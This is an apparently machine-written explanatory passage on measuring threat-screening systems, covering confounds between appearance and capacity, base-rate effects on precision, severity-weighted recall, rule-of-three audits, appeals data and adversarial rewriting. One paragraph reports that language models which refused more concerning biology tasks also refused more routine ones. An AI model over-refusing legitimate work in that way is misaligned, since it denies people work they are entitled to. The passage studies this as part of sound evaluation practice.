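|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 95 of 100 flagged | 30 of 100 flagged | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| Incapable | 60 of 100 flagged | 5 of 100 flagged | 65 of 200 (32.5%) |
| All | 155 of 200 (77.5%) | 35 of 200 (17.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |

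The screen mainly follows appearance. An alarming appearance raises the chance of a flag by 60 percentage points (from 17.5% to 77.5%), while capacity raises it by only 30 (from 32.5% to 62.5%). The company might miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy measures. If the capable cases are the ones the screen should catch, its recall is 62.5% and its false positive rate is 32.5%, so Youden's J, the difference between them, is 0.30, which might suggest that the screen detects capacity moderately well.

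The same thing is visible in the two groups whose appearance and capacity don't match. The screen flagged 60 of the incapable people who sounded alarming and only 30 of the capable people who sounded plain. A screen that followed capacity would flag more of the capable people. With 100 cases in each group, chance could easily shift the 30-point gap by 13 points in either direction, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

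The result of the comparison depends on how much the cases differ. If the alarming messages are lurid and the capable people have only slightly more access than the others, almost any screen will seem to follow appearance. The company should therefore choose cases from the range seen in real use, and publish examples. If it wants the screen to respond to intent as well, it needs eight groups instead of four.

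Most existing tests of language models vary less than this. *BioTIER* (2026) has 398 biology prompts that models should refuse when they come from ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. It therefore measures both kinds of error, but if the two sets also differ in wording, a model could do well by responding to the wording alone. *RefusalBench* goes further by keeping the task the same within each set of prompts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) pairs routine biology tasks with concerning ones written without obvious warning words. Models that refused more of the concerning tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones, so a high refusal rate on the concerning tasks would have been misleading on its own.

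### From the test to real use

In the test of 400 cases, 125 of the 190 flagged cases are capable, a precision of 66%. Precision would be far lower in real use, because half of the test cases are capable and few real ones are. The mix of appearances would also differ from the test, since most people write plainly. Suppose the same screen checks 100,000 real cases.

| | Real cases | Share flagged in the test | Expected flags |
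|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, alarming | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Capable, plain | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Incapable, alarming | 1,900 | 60% | 1,140 |
| Incapable, plain | 98,000 | 5% | 4,900 |

Only 43 of the 6,083 flagged cases are capable, so precision is 0.7%. Recall falls to 43%, because most of the capable people now look plain, and the false positive rate falls to 6%. The test's overall recall and false positive rate therefore don't carry over to real use either. The rate within each of the four groups may carry over, if the test cases resemble real ones.

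*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector that had a precision of 100% and 91% on two datasets in which most or all of the cases were genuine. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% of cases were genuine, its precision was 18%. Averaging the first two figures would have given an estimate of about 95%, whereas a calculation from the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate predicted almost exactly 18%.

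Base rates can also change which of two screens looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, a combination of several detectors would have a precision of 13%, while one of the single detectors would have 57%, because the combination's false positive rate was more than nine times as high. Since companies rarely know the base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

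A balanced test is still useful, because a random sample of 400 real cases would probably contain no capable person and so could not measure recall. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, proposed a compromise in 2024 for testing software that detects terrorist and child abuse material. Most of the test data would be harmless, as in real use, but the share of illegal material would be larger than services usually see. The data would also include extra "near-neighbours", such as religious material that shares features with terrorist content.

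### Weighting errors by severity

Recall counts every miss equally, although some misses do far more damage than others. Suppose a test has 100 capable cases, of which 98 could each cause $1,000 of damage and two could each cause $1 million. One screen misses ten of the small cases. Another misses nine small cases and one large one. Both have a recall of 90%, but they differ greatly in the share of possible damage that they catch:

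severity-weighted recall = possible damage in flagged cases / possible damage in all capable cases

The result is 99.5% for the screen that missed only small cases and 52% for the one that missed a large case.

How often each kind of case occurs matters as well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate for each kind of harm by how common that kind is in real conversations. Adding severity gives an estimate of the damage that misses cause in a year:

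yearly damage from misses = capable cases per year × share missed × average damage per missed case

One has to work this out separately for each kind of harm and then add up the results. Not every capable person acts, so the average must include those who cause no damage. False flags need weights too, because an hour's delay to a payment harms an innocent person much less than a visit from armed police.

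The weights are partly guesses, and a single case with enormous possible damage can decide the result. A company should publish the unweighted errors too, and show whether its conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. Otherwise it could choose the weights that make its screen look best.

### Auditing the cases that the screen let pass

A prepared test contains only the dangers its designers thought of, so somebody also has to examine real cases that the screen let pass. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, a study of a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 random posts, and a third settled their disagreements. Bluesky had flagged six of the 27 posts they found harmful, so its recall, the share of harmful posts it caught, was 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true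 figure could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%.

The six posts all belonged to types that Bluesky mostly detects automatically, such as sexual images. Bluesky missed all 17 harmful posts of the types that moderators usually label by hand, such as threats and intolerance. A sample of flagged posts would not have revealed this. In one such sample, the researchers agreed with Bluesky on 84% of the posts.

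Harmful posts are fairly common on Bluesky, but an audit for rare dangers may find nothing. If a share *p* of the passed cases is dangerous, the chance that *n* random audits find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* audits without a miss:

95% upper bound on the dangerous share of passed cases ≈ 3/*n*

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The table applies it to a platform whose screen has passed about 10 million users.

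| Random audits, none dangerous | Upper bound on the dangerous share | Missed users this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

If the screen had caught 90 dangerous users, its recall could still be below 1% after 3,000 clean audits, and as low as 47% even after 300,000. The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody saw in a trial look more common than they are.

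The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every dangerous case. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Auditors can also mistake harmless cases for dangerous ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily audits at Pinterest, where a language model labels the samples. They calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the violations it reports will be false.

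Pinterest needs fewer audits because it samples widely viewed and suspicious items more often. It then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection, so the overall estimate stays unbiased. A company concerned with capacity could sample by access instead. Suppose a screen lets through a million messages, including 10,000 from people with access to a water plant. Auditors check 1,000 messages from people with access and find three dangerous ones, then check 1,000 of the others and find none. Each message in the first sample represents ten, so the best estimate is about 30 missed cases. But by the rule of three, there could still be up to 2,970 among the other 990,000 messages. To rule those out, the company would have to show that people without access could not cause the harm.

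Searching for cases that resemble flagged ones is quicker but less suitable for this purpose. Singh and colleagues took 336 flagged posts with images and found the most similar unflagged post for each. At least 36 of these were harmful posts that Bluesky had missed, compared with 21 in the random sample of 1,000. But such a search would miss the contractor's polite question about alarm logs, because it doesn't resemble anything the screen flags.

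### Following flagged cases and repeating the test

For flagged cases, the company should record what investigators found about the person's capacity, such as whether they had keys, weapons or working code, not just whether police arrested anyone. The company will also learn of some of the harmless cases through appeals.

Few people appeal, and those who do are not typical, so the share of successful appeals is a bad estimate of the error rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the number of successful appeals can still give a minimum. In their invented example, a platform aims to be wrong in no more than 3% of removals. It removes a million items and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, whatever happened to people who didn't appeal. The platform has therefore missed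 its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favours. Confirmed reports of harmful items that the screen let pass also give a minimum number of misses.

A small number of appeals or reports does not prove that a screen makes few errors, because people may have stayed silent. The method also measures errors against the platform's own rules. If those rules ban violent language, the student would lose his appeal and his case would not count as an error, even though he could not have burned down the office.

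A good result also holds only for a limited time, because people who mean harm can learn what the screen flags. If all the capable people in the 400-case test started to write plainly, J would fall from 0.30 to just below zero. A company can check for this weakness before launch by asking testers who know what the screen flags to rewrite the capable cases without changing what those cases would enable. It should then repeat the test with new cases at regular intervals. Under the sample questions in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026; CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse), developers get only one point out of five for studies shorter than six months. Ofcom would prefer studies longer than a year.

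### What gets in the way

Nobody observes prevented harm, which makes it hard to test whether a screen predicts violence. This is less of a problem for testing whether a screen follows capacity, because investigators can check whether a person has a key or a gun even if no attack follows. But they can't search the homes of a random sample of harmless users to find out how many of them also have guns, and a company can audit what people wrote much more easily than what they are able to do.

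Experts also disagree about capacity. Even a perfect screen would score a J of only 0.8 on a balanced test if 10% of the labels in each group were wrong. *BioTIER* required its experts to reach consensus on every prompt. *SciHazard* (2026) had three specialists label each sample independently, which shows how often they disagree. If they disagree mostly about the capable cases that look plain, the company should know that before it attributes the misses to the screen.

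*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of the HaloGuard screening model re-examined 1,420 apparent errors from their tests. They found that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts wrongly labelled harmful, including obvious exaggeration and jokes, while only 3% of the apparent false positives had the wrong label. The original labels were apparently based on how harmful the prompts looked. But the developers benefit when an apparent error turns out to be a labelling mistake, and rechecking only the errors can't reveal cases where the screen and the label were both wrong. A fairer check would also cover a random sample of the cases that the screen seemed to get right.

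Test material can be dangerous. A realistic set of capable cases might contain working attack code or a usable recipe for a poison, and anyone who stole it would gain that capacity. Testers can replace the dangerous details with harmless ones, but then they no longer know how the screen would treat the real thing. Some material, such as child abuse images, is also illegal to hold, so testing software on it would require special legal agreements and secure computers. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated the first-year cost of an accreditation scheme with independent testing at £1.2 million to £9.3 million, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for a scheme that only audited developers' evidence.

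Ofcom recommended the cheaper version in May 2026, partly to avoid undue cost and complexity. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September. Ofcom's draft set no maximum error rate. Assessors would grade the evidence developers submitted, including the developers' own measurements of the false positive rate. Ofcom had considered telling developers which data to use, but it acknowledged there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly.
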